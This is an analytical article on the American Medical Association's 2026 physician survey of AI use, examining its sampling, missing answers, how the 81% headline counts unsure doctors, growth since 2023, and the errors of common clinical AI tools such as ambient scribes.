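# The American Medical Association's 2026 survey of physicians' AI use

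## The survey, its sponsor and how it was carried out

For its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organization of physicians in the United States, asked 1,692 U.S. doctors about artificial intelligence (AI). The survey covered whether they use AI at work, for which tasks, what good and harm they expect from it, and what would lead them to use it more. In March 2026 the AMA announced that 81% of physicians use AI professionally, up from 38% in 2023. The 81% includes the 72% of respondents who ticked at least one named use of AI in their practice and another 9% who were unsure which AI uses their practice offers.

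Whether these percentages hold for American doctors in general depends on how the AMA found its respondents and how many answered each question. The AMA published the number of answers behind its main results, but not how it found the respondents or how many others it asked.

### The AMA and its stake in AI

The AMA is a membership association, and much of its work is lobbying on what Medicare pays doctors, insurers' approval rules, and which other professions may do work that doctors regard as theirs. Its press release on the survey, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, describes it as the only medical association that convenes more than 190 state and specialty medical societies. The AMA also publishes the medical journal JAMA and its sister journals.

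In AMA documents, "AI" stands for "augmented intelligence". The AMA (2023) noted in its report on the first round of the survey that this is its own term for what most people call artificial intelligence. The technology is the same, but the word "augmented" expresses the AMA's position that the software should assist physicians and never replace them. When the results came out, John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, said that AI must "be designed to enhance—not replace—physicians" (O'Reilly, 2026, *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*). Another press release, *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don't call it doctor*, distinguished AI as a supporting tool from the practice of medicine. In August, Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, reported on an AMA framework that keeps doctors at the center of patient care. The survey questions just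 use "AI".

The AMA's Center for Digital Health and AI issued the 2026 results. The AMA launched the Center in October 2025, and O'Reilly (2025) reported in *4 ways the AMA will help physicians drive the future of health AI* that Whyte would present it that same day at HLTH, a large health conference in Las Vegas. The AMA said the Center was meant to give physicians a central role in shaping and introducing new medical technology. It works with regulators and technology companies on standards for safe use, tries to make tools fit the way clinics run, trains doctors and health systems, and builds partnerships with industry, researchers and government. In the launch announcement, the AMA cited the previous round of the survey, from 2024, as a sign of doctors' growing enthusiasm, and listed their worries about privacy, reliability and safety as issues for the Center to address.

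The survey is both research and campaign material. The AMA benefits if many doctors are using AI, because that makes the subject urgent. It also benefits if they want a say in how AI enters their practices, because the Center exists to win them that say. There is a commercial tie as well. The JAMA journals have an agreement to supply their full text to OpenEvidence, an AI search tool for doctors, as O'Reilly mentions in the AMA's own article on the results. These interests are no reason to think that the AMA distorted its numbers, but they are a reason to read the methods pages before the press release. The AMA's report prints the 72% and the 9% separately and contains several cautions that the press release lacks.

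### The AI that a doctor meets

The term "AI" covers very different things in a doctor's working day, and how much of it a doctor notices depends a good deal on how it was introduced.

Some of the AI that doctors use is built into the electronic health record (EHR), the software in which a practice or hospital keeps its patients' records. An EHR may draft a reply to a patient's message or summarize a long chart before a visit, all in a program the doctor already has open all day. Employers buy other tools, such as the ambient AI scribe, which listens to a visit and drafts the note for the clinician to check and sign. Doctors also open some tools on a phone without asking anyone, such as ChatGPT, a general chatbot, or OpenEvidence, which answers verified clinicians' medical questions and cites the literature. In August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's release, 22% of the AMA's respondents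 already used ChatGPT, Bard or a similar commercial product in their professional lives, most of them only occasionally.

Those examples are all generative AI, meaning AI that produces new text, images or other content. The AMA's list of "use cases" is broader. In 2023 it had 15 entries, including translation, help with diagnosis, prediction of patients' health risks, triage, analysis of data from wearable devices, and surgical simulation. The 2026 list had 17, and the additions included virtual patients for training and chatbots that deal with patients on clinical matters. The AMA's definition of AI in the 2023 report does little to narrow the range, because it describes AI's benefits (better clinical decisions, less tedious work) without specifying what sort of software qualifies.

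Doctors can report only the AI they know about, and in 2024 many were unsure whether they were using any. *Opportunities & Tensions* (Lozovatsky, 2025), a set of AMA slides on that year's results, reports two questions about awareness. The AMA asked doctors whether they were using AI-enabled tools for clinical purposes, with five possible answers from certain that they were to certain that they were not. Some 42% chose one of the three answers in between, as did 54% when asked about administrative tools, such as those for scheduling or billing. About three-quarters of respondents also called it very or extremely important to be able to opt in or out of new AI tools, a wish that makes most sense where doctors are given tools they did not choose.

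The 2026 survey distinguishes AI tools that a doctor's institution provides or sponsors from those it does not, but in the published results this distinction appears only in a question about patient privacy. In the question about use, a doctor who looks things up with AI on a personal phone and a doctor whose hospital has installed an AI scribe in every exam room each count as one user.

### Dates

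The AMA surveyed physicians over 19 days, from January 15 to February 2, 2026, and published the results on March 12, which is still the date on its web article about the survey. The 81% figure therefore reflects what doctors reported before many of the AI models in use in late 2026 existed.

The first round of the survey took place in August 2023, the next in the fall of 2024 and the latest at the start of 2026. The press release describes the survey as annual since 2023, but each gap was longer than a year and no round fell in 2025. The change from one round to the next is therefore not a yearly rate of growth.

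### Who answered

The respondents appear to be a fair spread of working doctors by region, specialty and workplace. Of them, 35% were in the South, 22% in the Midwest, 22% in the Northeast and 21% in the West. Primary care doctors made up 25%, hospital-based specialists 20%, medical specialists 15% and surgical specialists 13%. The AMA counts pediatrics (10%), psychiatry (8%) and obstetrics and gynecology (6%) separately, which leaves 3% in other fields or with none stated. Group practice was the most common workplace, at 38%, followed by hospitals at 24%, solo practice at 11% and medical schools at 9%. The remaining 17% worked in other settings or did not specify one.

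The median respondent had practiced for 20 years after residency, spent 35 hours a week on direct patient care and worked in a practice with 26 physicians. About 23% owned all or part of their practice, down from 28% (305 of 1,081) in 2023, so the sample has shifted somewhat toward employed doctors. The report doesn't show whether this reflects a real change in the profession or a change in which doctors the AMA reached.

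The AMA says the respondents represented "a broad range of specialties, geographic regions, career stages, and practice settings". A sample with that range can still overrepresent doctors who enjoy new software.

The 2026 report does not identify the survey's sampling frame, the list from which physicians were chosen. The 2023 sample came from the AMA Physician Professional Data file, the association's database of American physicians, including nonmembers, and the questionnaire ran on Qualtrics, a commercial survey platform. The AMA may well have used the same file for 2026, but it could also have written to its members or bought access to a commercial panel of doctors. Each of these methods would reach a different group of physicians.

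The 2026 report, like the 2023 one, also doesn't give the response rate, the share of invited people who took part. The results would deserve a good deal of trust if the AMA had invited 3,000 doctors to get its 1,692 responses, but less if it had invited 100,000, because the respondents would then be a small and possibly unrepresentative minority.

The 2026 report does not mention weighting, which pollsters often use to make a sample match the population in age, region or specialty by counting some answers more heavily than others. The AMA states only that it calculated percentages from the number of respondents who answered each question, which suggests that it counted every answer equally. The report also doesn't compare its respondents with the whole profession on any of these traits, so readers cannot tell how much weighting would have changed the results.

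The figures describe the physicians who responded to the survey. The AMA's executive summary gives a share of "physician respondents", but the press release omits "respondents" and refers to "more than four in five physicians".

The 2023 data give some idea of how much the mix of respondents can affect the results. The AMA divided that sample by attitude to technology. It called 525 doctors "tech adopters" because they said they take up new technology before most of their peers. It called the other 556 "tech averse", although most of them said they adopt new technology when their peers do. AI tools were seen as an advantage for patient care by 76% of the adopters and 55% of the rest, or 65% overall. If adopters had made up 70% of the sample instead of 49%, the same opinions would have produced an overall figure of about 70%. Even a fairly large distortion in who took part would therefore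 have moved the result by only five points, too little to change the main finding. The effect on reported AI use might be larger, since doctors who take up technology early are more likely to be using it. The 2026 questionnaire again asked doctors about their orientation toward innovation, but the AMA's report leaves out the answers, so nobody outside the AMA can check whether adopters made up a larger share this time.

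The AMA's report gives a sample of 1,692 doctors, and its web article gives "nearly 1,700". TechTarget's trade-press article on the survey, *Data privacy, AI safety assurances key to physician adoption of AI*, gives 2,051 without explaining the number. Its other figures match the AMA's, so it plainly describes the same survey, and 1,692 is the figure to use.

### How many answered each question

Not all of the 1,692 respondents answered every question. In 2023 and 2024 the AMA kept only the doctors who completed the whole questionnaire. In 2026 it also kept what it calls qualified partial responses, from people who answered enough to be useful, though it does not say how much was enough. Each percentage is therefore based on the number of respondents who answered that question.

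| Question in the 2026 survey | Answers | Share of the 1,692 |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI give an advantage in caring for patients? | 1,692 | 100% |
| How will AI affect efficiency, privacy and other factors? | 1,603 | 95% |
| What matters in adopting an AI tool? | 1,490 | 88% |
| Which regulatory actions would raise trust? | 1,419 | 84% |
| Which AI uses do you incorporate into your practice? | 1,342 | 79% |
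| How could AI affect wellbeing and burnout? | 1,262 | 75% |
| How concerned are you about loss of skills? | 1,163 | 69% |

All respondents gave a general opinion of AI, but a fifth did not report whether they use it. The steady fall in responses looks like people quitting partway through a long questionnaire, although the AMA does not describe the order of its questions.

The rule change also affects comparisons with earlier years. Only 1,163 people answered the question about loss of skills, so at least 179 of the 1,342 doctors who answered the question about use did not. If the AMA put both questions to everyone, the stricter rule of 2023 and 2024 would have excluded at least 13% of the doctors on whose answers the 72% figure is based. The report does not show whether these doctors use AI more or less than those who finished the survey.

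Only 422 doctors answered a question about the kind of evidence they look for in an AI tool, evidently because the AMA put it only to those who had just picked clinical evidence as something that would help them. About a third of respondents had picked it, which almost exactly matches the number of answers. The 2023 figures also match (378 answers, 35% of 1,081). The question's percentages therefore describe that group, not doctors in general.

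### Sampling error and missing answers

The familiar way to express the uncertainty in a survey is the margin of error. The AMA's report does not print one, but it is easy to calculate. For a share *p* among *n* people drawn at random, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With *p* at 0.72 and *n* at 1,342, the square root is about 0.0123 and the margin is 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points either way. This gives a range from just under 70% to just over 74%. If the AMA had repeatedly drawn 1,342 names at random from all American physicians, and every one of them had replied, the true share would have been within 2.4 points of the survey's result about 95% of the time.

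The share of respondents who named at least one use of AI rose from 38% in 2023 to 72% in 2026. Sampling error can't explain this 34-point rise, because the margin of error on a difference between two samples of these sizes is just under four points.

The formula uses only the result and the number of answers. It assumes that those who answered are a random selection of those who might have, so it does not account for differences between them and the people who did not answer. The AMA's survey was voluntary, and 350 of its 1,692 respondents are missing from the question about use. Of the other 1,342, about 966 (72%) named a use. The share of users among all respondents would be 57% (966 of 1,692) if none of the missing 350 used AI, and 78% (1,316 of 1,692) if all of them did.

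That range is 21 points wide, compared with just under five for the sampling error, and it requires no assumption about why people skipped the question. Neither end is likely. If the missing doctors used AI at half the rate of the others, which seems a fairly pessimistic guess, the share for the whole sample would be about 65%. Doctors with no interest in AI may have tired sooner of answering questions about it, which would lower the figure, but heavy users may also have run out of time between patients. All 350 of the missing doctors answered at least the opening question about AI's advantages, so the AMA could help settle this by comparing their replies with everyone else's. It has not published that comparison.

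A larger sample with 10,000 answers would cut the margin of error to under one point, but if a fifth of respondents still skipped the question, the range from missing answers would be just as wide as it is now.

The AMA can count these 350, but not the doctors who were invited and never began the survey, who may matter far more to an estimate for the whole profession. If, for illustration, one in ten invited doctors took part, the same worst-case reasoning would put the share of all invited doctors who use AI anywhere from about 6% to about 98%. Neither extreme is plausible, but with a response rate that low, the 72% would rest almost entirely on the assumption that doctors who answer surveys about AI use it about as much as doctors who don't. The survey's own data can't test that assumption.

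## What the 81% counts and how far use has grown since 2023

The figures for use at work all come from one question. The AMA showed doctors a list of 17 uses of AI and asked which, if any, "do you currently incorporate into your practice?" Doctors could tick as many as they liked, or they could answer "None of the above" or say they weren't sure what AI was available to them. The AMA has not published the exact wording of that last option, but its chart labels it "Uncertain which AI use cases their practice offers".

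Of the 1,342 doctors who answered, 72% selected at least one named use, 9% chose the unsure option and 19% chose "None of the above". The 81% combines the first two groups. Next to the chart, the AMA describes them as doctors reporting "any awareness or use of AI". In the same report's executive summary, it says they "currently use AI in a professional context", and in the press release it says they "use AI in their practices".

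The last two descriptions don't fit the 121 unsure doctors, who did not tick a use. "Awareness" is also an odd word for them, since they said they did not know.

The 81% also combines two kinds of answer. Doctors who tick a use are describing their own work, while those who pick the unsure option are describing what they know about their practice's software. A doctor who is certain she uses no AI but doesn't know what her hospital has bought could truthfully pick either "None of the above" or the unsure option. The AMA would count her as a non-user in the first case and include her in the 81% in the second.

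### The 66% announced for 2024

The AMA calculated its headline figure for the previous round in the same way but did not show this at the time. Its 2026 report is the first to divide the 2024 respondents into 48% who ticked a named use, 18% who were unsure and 34% who ticked none. The first two groups add up to the 66% that the AMA announced in February 2025 as the share of doctors using AI.

The AMA had earlier clearly presented the 66% as the share of physicians using AI. Its press release, *Physician enthusiasm grows for health care AI*, said that 66% of those surveyed "indicated they currently use AI in their practice". Henry (2025), in the AMA news article *2 in 3 physicians are using health AI*, called the figure a usage rate. The hardest source to reconcile with the 2026 report is a set of slides presented in June 2025 by Lozovatsky, the AMA's vice president of digital health innovations.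 A caption in the slides defines the 66% as the share of doctors who said they were using AI for at least one of the 15 purposes listed in the survey, but more than a quarter of the doctors counted in that figure had not said so. The 2026 report labels the same 66% "any awareness or use", and the AMA does not comment on the change.

This may have been an innocent mistake. The 2023 questionnaire had no unsure option, so subtracting the 62% of respondents who ticked "None of the above" from 100 gave the correct share of users, the 38% that Robeznieks reported in *Big majority of doctors see upsides to using health care AI*. The AMA added an unsure option in 2024, and the same subtraction then gives 66%, which counts unsure doctors as users. The AMA has not explained how it calculated the number, so this is a guess, but it fits the arithmetic.

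The mistake, if it was one, made 2024 look like an extraordinary year. The headline of Henry's article gave a 78% rise in use since 2023, though the percentages in the article give 74%, and rounding doesn't fully explain the difference. If only doctors who named a use are counted, the share rose from 38% to 48%, an increase of about 26%. In the AMA's *Artificial intelligence survey*, a 2025 interview about the results, Lozovatsky said that in a long career in health care software she had never seen use of a technology grow so fast in a year, except perhaps during COVID. A ten-point rise would probably not have prompted that remark. *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists*, a 2026 survey study of hospital doctors, also cites the AMA for an increase in AI use from 38% to 66%.

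### When the growth came

With the split for each round, it is possible to follow two measures of use over time.

| Share of respondents | August 2023 | Fall 2024 | January–February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticked at least one named use | 38% | 48% | 72% |
| Unsure which AI uses their practice offers | not an option | 18% | 9% |
| None of the above | 62% | 34% | 19% |
| The AMA's headline figure | 38% | 66% | 81% |

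Use roughly doubled on either measure. The share of doctors naming a use grew by a factor of 1.9 and the headline figure by a factor of 2.1, so the AMA's "more than double" holds only if the unsure doctors are counted.

The two measures give different pictures of when most of the growth happened. The survey rounds were spaced similarly, about 15 and then 14 months apart. The share of doctors naming a use rose by 10 points and then by 24, so about 70% of its growth came after November 2024. The headline figure rose by 28 points and then by 15, so about two-thirds of its growth came before then. Someone who followed only the AMA's announcements would therefore conclude that adoption had been slowing as it approached its ceiling, even though growth in the named uses sped up.

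The 2023 figure for AI use is not directly comparable with later ones. In 2023, doctors who were unsure had to guess at a use or tick "None of the above", which counted them as non-users. From 2024 on, they could say they were unsure and were counted as users. Some of the 28-point jump would therefore have appeared even if no doctor's use of AI had changed.

The series of named uses avoids that problem but may have a smaller one. Some of the unsure doctors might have ticked a use without the new option to express doubt. If so, they would have counted as users under the old rules, and the 48% is a little too low to compare directly with the 38%.

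Pew Research Center ran an experiment in an online survey in which only some respondents could answer "Don't know". Those who chose it would otherwise have split about equally between saying they had some confidence and saying they had not too much. If the AMA's unsure option worked the same way, half of the unsure doctors would otherwise have ticked a use. The comparable figures would then be 38%, 57% and about 76%, which is steady growth of 19 or 20 points per survey round.

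The general case is simple to write down. Let *f* be the fraction of unsure doctors who would have ticked a use if they had been made to choose. The comparable share of users is then 48 + 18*f* in 2024 and 72 + 9*f* in 2026, and the rises are

10 + 18*f* points in the first interval and 24 − 9*f* in the second.

These are the rises in named uses when *f* is 0 and the rises in the headline figure when *f* is 1. The rises before and after 2024 are equal when *f* is about 0.52, so growth sped up after 2024 if fewer than about half of the unsure doctors would have ticked a use.

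Half seems high, because Pew asked for an opinion, on which people can lean either way, while the AMA asked doctors to pick out specific things they do, such as drafting visit notes with AI. A doctor who doesn't know what AI her practice has is more likely to tick "None of the above" than to pick one of the 15 uses listed. The acceleration is therefore probably real.

### Whether the unsure doctors belong in the count

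The best argument for the AMA's figure is that doctors can easily use much of medical AI without knowing it. Most of the large EHR companies have added AI to their products, including tools that predict a patient's risk or flag requests likely to need an insurer's approval, and Medical Economics' *10 things every physician should know about AI in medical practice* (2026) starts from the premise that its readers are probably using some already. Employers do not always announce these features. One doctor in a survey reported in Today's Hospitalist's *Physicians like AI but not the tech their practices are using* complained that "tools just appear in the EHR one day". Gallup (2025) likewise found that nearly all Americans regularly use products with AI in them and that almost two-thirds don't realize it.

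On this view, counting only the doctors who can name a use gives too low a figure, and it is reasonable to add some of those who can't. The AMA was also open about both numbers in 2026, printing them on the same page of its report.

But if the aim is to include use that doctors don't recognize, there is no reason to stop at those who said they were unsure. Some of the 19% who ticked "None of the above" presumably have AI in their EHR too, as did some of the 62% in 2023. Counting them might make the share of users very high in all three rounds, and the doubling would shrink or disappear. The AMA included possible unrecognized use in the later figures but not in the first.

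Medical Economics also notes in the same article that many practices have AI features they have never switched on. An unsure doctor may work in one of those practices, or in a practice with no AI at all. The AMA has no data on which of these is most common. It states in its methods that the survey does not verify what organizations have installed.

EMARKETER's *81% of doctors report AI use, but ‘deskilling’ is a top concern* (2026) instead describes the 81% as physicians who report that their organization uses AI in some capacity. This is closer in one respect, since the unsure option was about the workplace. But a doctor who is unsure what her practice offers is not reporting that it offers AI. The description also doesn't fit some of the 72%, since a doctor in solo practice who reads AI summaries of research on a phone has no larger organization to report on.

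A more practical objection is that confusion can raise the headline figure. If a hospital installed several tools without telling anyone, and some of its doctors switched their answer from "None of the above" to "unsure" as a result, the AMA's measure of use would rise even if those doctors never opened the tools. If the hospital then ran a training session and the doctors learned that none of the tools was for them, the measure would fall again.

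Something similar may affect a comparison the AMA drew from the 2024 data. Robeznieks (2025), in *Ready for health AI?*, reported that 72% of employed doctors used AI, against 64% of those in private practice. (The 72% matches the 2026 share of doctors naming a use only by coincidence.) Both figures are far above the 48% of doctors who named a use that year, so they evidently include those who were unsure. Lozovatsky attributed the difference mostly to cost, since employers pay for the tools and bring them to their doctors, while doctors in private practice have to find, vet and buy their own. That is plausible, but doctors whose employers choose the software are also less likely to know what is in it, so part of the eight-point gap could reflect a difference in knowledge rather than use. The AMA has not published the breakdown that would separate the two.

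The distortion is at least getting smaller. Unsure doctors made up 27% of the headline figure in 2024 and 11% in 2026.

### How certain doctors were in 2024

The 2024 survey's two questions about awareness help show how many doctors knew they were using AI. Lozovatsky gives the full range of answers.

| Answer in 2024 | Administrative tools | Clinical tools |
|---|---|---|
| Certain I use them | 25% | 32% |
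| Believe I do, not entirely sure | 14% | 13% |
| Unsure | 21% | 14% |
| Believe I don't, not entirely sure | 19% | 15% |
| Certain I don't | 21% | 26% |

The AMA did not publish how the answers overlap, but the totals set limits on the share of doctors who were certain that they used at least one kind of AI. That share is at most 57% (25 + 32), if no doctor was certain of using both kinds, and at least 32%, if everyone certain about administrative tools was also certain about clinical ones. The true figure is probably not near the top of this range, because a doctor who knows about one kind of AI tool is likely to know about the other.

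The 48% who named a use is well within that range, but the 66% is above it. Even on the most generous assumption, at least nine points of the 66% must have come from doctors who weren't certain they used any AI.

The same reasoning applies to doctors who use no AI. At most 21% were certain they used none, because that required certainty on both questions. Yet 34% ticked "None of the above" on the list of uses. So at least 13% of respondents, over a third of those who ticked "none", either had some doubt about whether they used AI or used a tool that wasn't on the list. This supports the AMA's general point that more doctors have some contact with AI than name a use. It doesn't support where the AMA drew the line between users and non-users, because doubt was common among the supposed non-users too.

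The AMA says the 2026 questionnaire also covered awareness of administrative and clinical AI tools, but the report doesn't include those results. They would show whether doctors had become more certain in general or had just stopped choosing the unsure option on one question.

### Other changes between the rounds

The AMA warns that changes to the questionnaire "limit strict comparability across all survey waves". Besides the unsure option, three differences could have affected the 72% figure, and some matter much more than others.

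The longer list of uses probably matters least. A doctor whose only use of AI was one of the two additions (clinical chatbots for patients and virtual patients) counts as a user in 2026 but would not have in 2024. There can't be many such doctors, because neither addition made the top seven uses and the typical user ticks about three. The longer list might account for a percentage point or two.

Including people who didn't finish the questionnaire could matter more. If the stricter rule of earlier years would have excluded 179 of the doctors behind the 72%, and all 179 were users, the remaining group would have 787 users among 1,163 doctors, or 68%. If none of the 179 were users, it would have 966 among 1,163, or 83%. Both percentages are well above the 48% of 2024, so this change cannot have produced the rise, although it could have made the rise several points larger or smaller.

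The third difference is the hardest to deal with because it is a change in the doctors, not the survey. The AMA notes that some of the growth may come from doctors getting better at recognizing AI. For example, a doctor whose EHR had been summarizing charts since early 2024 may have ticked "unsure" or "none" that fall because she didn't know this was AI. By January 2026 she had perhaps read about it or attended a training session, so she ticked "generation of chart summaries". She would then be counted in the 72% after being left out of the 48%, even though her work hadn't changed.

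The share of unsure doctors fell by nine points between the two rounds. If all nine points were doctors who had already been using AI and later learned that they were, new use would account for 15 of the 24 points of growth. It could account for less, because some doctors who ticked "none" in 2024 also had doubts and could have since learned what their software was doing.

Most of the growth since 2024 probably reflects doctors using AI in new ways, rather than recognizing AI they already used. The use that grew most was summaries of medical research, which a doctor generally has to request and would find it hard to use for a year without noticing. A doctor might overlook an AI summary at the top of an ordinary web search, but it seems unlikely that very many read these at work in 2024 without realizing what they were.

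Changes of this kind are a common problem in AI surveys, and they can be large. Late in 2025, the US Census Bureau widened a question in its business survey from AI used "in producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function. As TechInformed reported, the share of businesses reporting AI use almost doubled between surveys, and the figures before and after can't be compared directly. The AMA's list of uses stayed nearly the same, so its count of named uses is a much better guide to change than its headline figure.

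### How many uses each doctor has

The AMA's press release also reports that the average number of AI uses per physician rose from 1.1 in 2023 to 2.3 in 2026. The AMA presented this as a sign that use was growing "in both prevalence and scope". More doctors were using AI, but the higher average is very little evidence that they were using it for more things.

The AMA doesn't say whether it averaged the number of uses over all respondents or only over those who use AI, but the published results show that it included everyone. Adding up the shares of respondents who ticked each use gives the average number of uses per respondent. For example, if 14% of doctors tick one use and 13% tick another, those two uses add 0.14 + 0.13 = 0.27 to the average. In 2023 the AMA published the shares for all 15 uses. They add up to 114%, or 1.14 uses per respondent, which rounds to the AMA's 1.1. The average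 therefore includes the 62% of respondents who reported no uses.

The 2026 average of 2.3 uses appears to cover all respondents, not only those who use AI. The AMA published shares for only the seven most common of the 17 uses: 39, 30, 28, 28, 19, 18 and 17%, which add up to 179%. If the average covered only users, who were 72% of respondents, the shares of all 17 uses would add up to about 166% (0.72 × 2.3). The top seven alone exceed that by more than rounding could explain. If the average covers all respondents, the shares add up to 230%, which leaves 51% for the other ten uses, or a plausible 5% or so each.

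To get the average for doctors who actually use AI, divide by the share of them:

- 2023: 1.14 ÷ 0.38 = 3.0 uses per user
- 2026: 2.3 ÷ 0.72 = 3.2 uses per user

The average number of AI uses per physician in the AMA's survey doubled almost entirely because there are almost twice as many users. The number of uses per user has barely changed, even though the 2026 survey listed two more uses.

A rough check for 2024 gives the same answer. The AMA has published the share of physicians reporting each of nine of the 15 uses that year, and those shares add up to 121%. If the other six had stayed at their 2023 levels, the total would be 151%, or about 3.1 uses for each of the 48% of physicians who named at least one.

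Some doctors may have expanded their use of AI even though the average number of uses stayed flat. Those already using it may have gone from three uses to five, while those who began after 2023 started with one or two and kept the average down. The AMA could show whether this happened by publishing how many respondents selected one use, two uses, and so on.

A typical doctor's three uses might include the same software counted twice, because several entries on the AMA's list overlap. One covers visit notes and another covers progress notes, which are a type of visit note. A doctor with a single AI scribe that writes up the visit and drafts the patient's instructions could reasonably tick both. EMARKETER called the uses AI "applications", which makes them sound like separate products.

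### AI at home, and chatbots at work in 2023

The AMA also asked in 2026 how often doctors use AI outside work, and 35% said daily, 29% several times a week, 13% about once a week, 12% about once a month and 12% never. More than three-quarters use it at least weekly. The AMA took this as evidence that AI is now routine in doctors' lives, and wrote that their professional adoption "mirrors their expanded personal use".

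The question was very broad, though, covering AI-assisted internet search and customer service chatbots as well as image generators and tools like ChatGPT. A doctor who reads the AI answer above her search results every morning counts as a daily user. The 2023 question covered only ChatGPT, Bard and similar products, which 7% of physicians used often in their personal lives and 25% occasionally. Personal use has surely grown since then, but the two questions are too different to measure by how much.

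Almost all respondents (1,685 of 1,692) reported how often they use AI at home, including at least 343 of the 350 doctors missing from the question about AI in their practice. If these doctors use AI at home about as much as the others do, it would be easier to believe that the 72% holds for the whole sample.

The 2023 survey covered chatbot use at work in more detail than the 2026 report does. In 2023, 5% of doctors said they often used ChatGPT or a similar product professionally, 17% used one occasionally, 6% had tried one and did not intend to use one again, and 72% had not used one. Since 38% of the same respondents named at least one use of AI in their practice, at least 16% were using AI at work but not a chatbot of this kind. The 38% that the AMA reports has since doubled therefore includes many doctors who used other kinds of software, for tasks such as translation or help with a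 diagnosis.

The 2026 report does not separate frequent from occasional use of AI at work, so a doctor who looks up one AI research summary a month counts toward the 72% the same as one who dictates every note to an AI scribe.

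## What physicians use AI for, from research summaries to visit notes

Doctors mostly use AI to read and write text. Of the seven most common uses in the 2026 survey, only the seventh, assistive diagnosis, is about working out what is wrong with a patient. The 2023 figures in this table come from *Future of Health*, a report on AI in medicine by the AMA and the consulting firm Manatt Health.

| Use of AI | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
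|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | 6% | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 14% | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, medical charts or visit notes | 13% | 21% | 28% |
| Chart summaries | 8% | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 5% | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 11% | 14% | 18% |
| Assistive diagnosis | 11% | 12% | 17% |

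These percentages are of everyone who answered the question, including doctors who use no AI. More than half of the 72% who named a use get research summaries from AI (39% of all respondents).

Research summaries were only the tenth most common use in 2023. The share of doctors using AI for them has since grown more than sixfold, a rise of 33 percentage points, which O'Reilly reports correctly but the AMA prints as "+33%". The shares using it for chart summaries and draft replies have more than doubled since 2024. Visit documentation, the most common use in 2024, rose by only seven points. Translation rose by four, just outside the margin of error of about three points for that comparison.

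### The seven tasks and their errors

A doctor might ask AI for a research summary to find out whether a drug is safe in kidney disease or what the current screening guidelines are. The doctor could use a general chatbot or a medical one such as OpenEvidence. A wrong dose or an outdated guideline in the answer could affect every patient the doctor treats using it.

A chart summary condenses one patient's record. In the AMA's example, a patient arrives at an emergency department in a prolonged seizure, and software picks out recent medication changes and the drugs that the patient's allergies rule out. The AMA also warns that such a tool might list diagnoses the patient never had. Doctors are most likely to want a summary when they have no time to read the chart and are therefore least able to check the summary for errors.

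The AMA's list combines discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes into one answer. Other clinicians read progress notes to learn how a patient is doing, while patients follow discharge instructions at home, where nobody may notice a mistake. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report a draft that instructed a patient to take a medicine for one month when the doctor had said to continue it only under certain conditions. Another draft added an instruction to increase a dose if symptoms improved, contrary to the doctor's plan.

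The next answer covers billing codes, medical charts and visit notes. A wrong code can lead an insurer to refuse a claim or overpay. A false diagnosis in a visit note can mislead doctors who later read the chart.

AI can draft replies to questions that patients send through a patient portal, which is a practice's website or app. A bad draft does harm only if the doctor sends it, but doctors often miss the errors. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes a 2025 simulation in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed drafts for 18 messages. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the doctors missed about two-thirds of them. Drafts can also create work. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a large patient portal study in which errors and needless detail in the drafts gave doctors more to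 edit.

Doctors who have AI-drafted replies to patient messages may not use them much. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals at a large New York health system, who used 19.4% of the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found low use in live pilots, and clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts before sending them. A doctor who uses one draft in five can still accurately report in the AMA's survey that they use AI for this task.

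Translation is unusual because the doctor often can't check the result. A doctor who doesn't read the language can't tell if an instruction to stop a drug has been translated as an instruction to continue it.

The AMA's list doesn't define assistive diagnosis, which could cover both software that marks a suspicious spot on an X-ray and a chatbot that suggests causes for a rash. A false alarm can lead to unnecessary tests, and a missed finding can falsely reassure a doctor. Diagnostic AI is older than most of the other tools on the list but ranks low, perhaps because much of it serves a few specialties. The AMA counts 531 radiology devices among the 692 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved by October 2023.

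### How an ambient AI scribe works

An ambient AI scribe can produce several of these documents from one conversation. It works from the doctor's ordinary talk with the patient, whereas dictation software types what the doctor says to it. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) describes a chain of stages, each working only from the previous stage's output, so an early mistake can carry through to the note. Scribes are meant to spare doctors typing, and the largest study Kuhn cites found modest time savings on average.

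State laws on recording conversations differ, but professional guidance favors asking for the patient's consent before recording. Patients may want to know whether anyone keeps the audio, who can hear it, whether a company will train its software on it, and whether they can refuse without getting worse care. They may also talk about relatives, who have had no chance to agree to the recording.

Once the visit begins, a phone, tablet or laptop picks up voices and other noise in the room. It measures the sound thousands of times a second and stores the measurements as numbers. Some products save a recording first, while others process the sound as people speak. Either way, the scribe has only the sound, so if the doctor sees a swollen ankle and doesn't mention it, or the patient points to where it hurts, the software can't include that in the note.

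Speech recognition software then transcribes the sound by finding the most probable words. Background noise, unfamiliar accents, people talking over each other and drug names all make this harder. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that a Dutch-language scribe at one clinic transcribed the stomach drug pantoprazole as *plantenzorg* ("plant care") and the heart drug nebivolol as a statement that the patient reported no fun.

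Those mistakes are easy to spot, but it is harder to notice when the software confuses the speakers, because the words themselves may be right. The software can record a doctor's question as a symptom the patient reported, or a father's heart attack as the patient's own. Kuhn also cites research on home health visits in which speech recognition was less accurate for Black patients than for White ones.

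Next, a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, drafts a note from the transcript, following formatting instructions. The model has to leave out most of the conversation, and the review *For the record* points out that deciding what it can safely omit takes judgment, unlike transcription. The model can drop a symptom that mattered or add something nobody said. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited three commercial scribes and found that two of them recorded a treatment as given although the doctor had explicitly taken it back during the visit.

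The draft then goes to the doctor to correct and sign. Doctors are responsible for everything in a note they sign, including text they didn't write. Omissions are hard to catch because nothing on the page marks them, and doctors may check a smoothly written note less closely.

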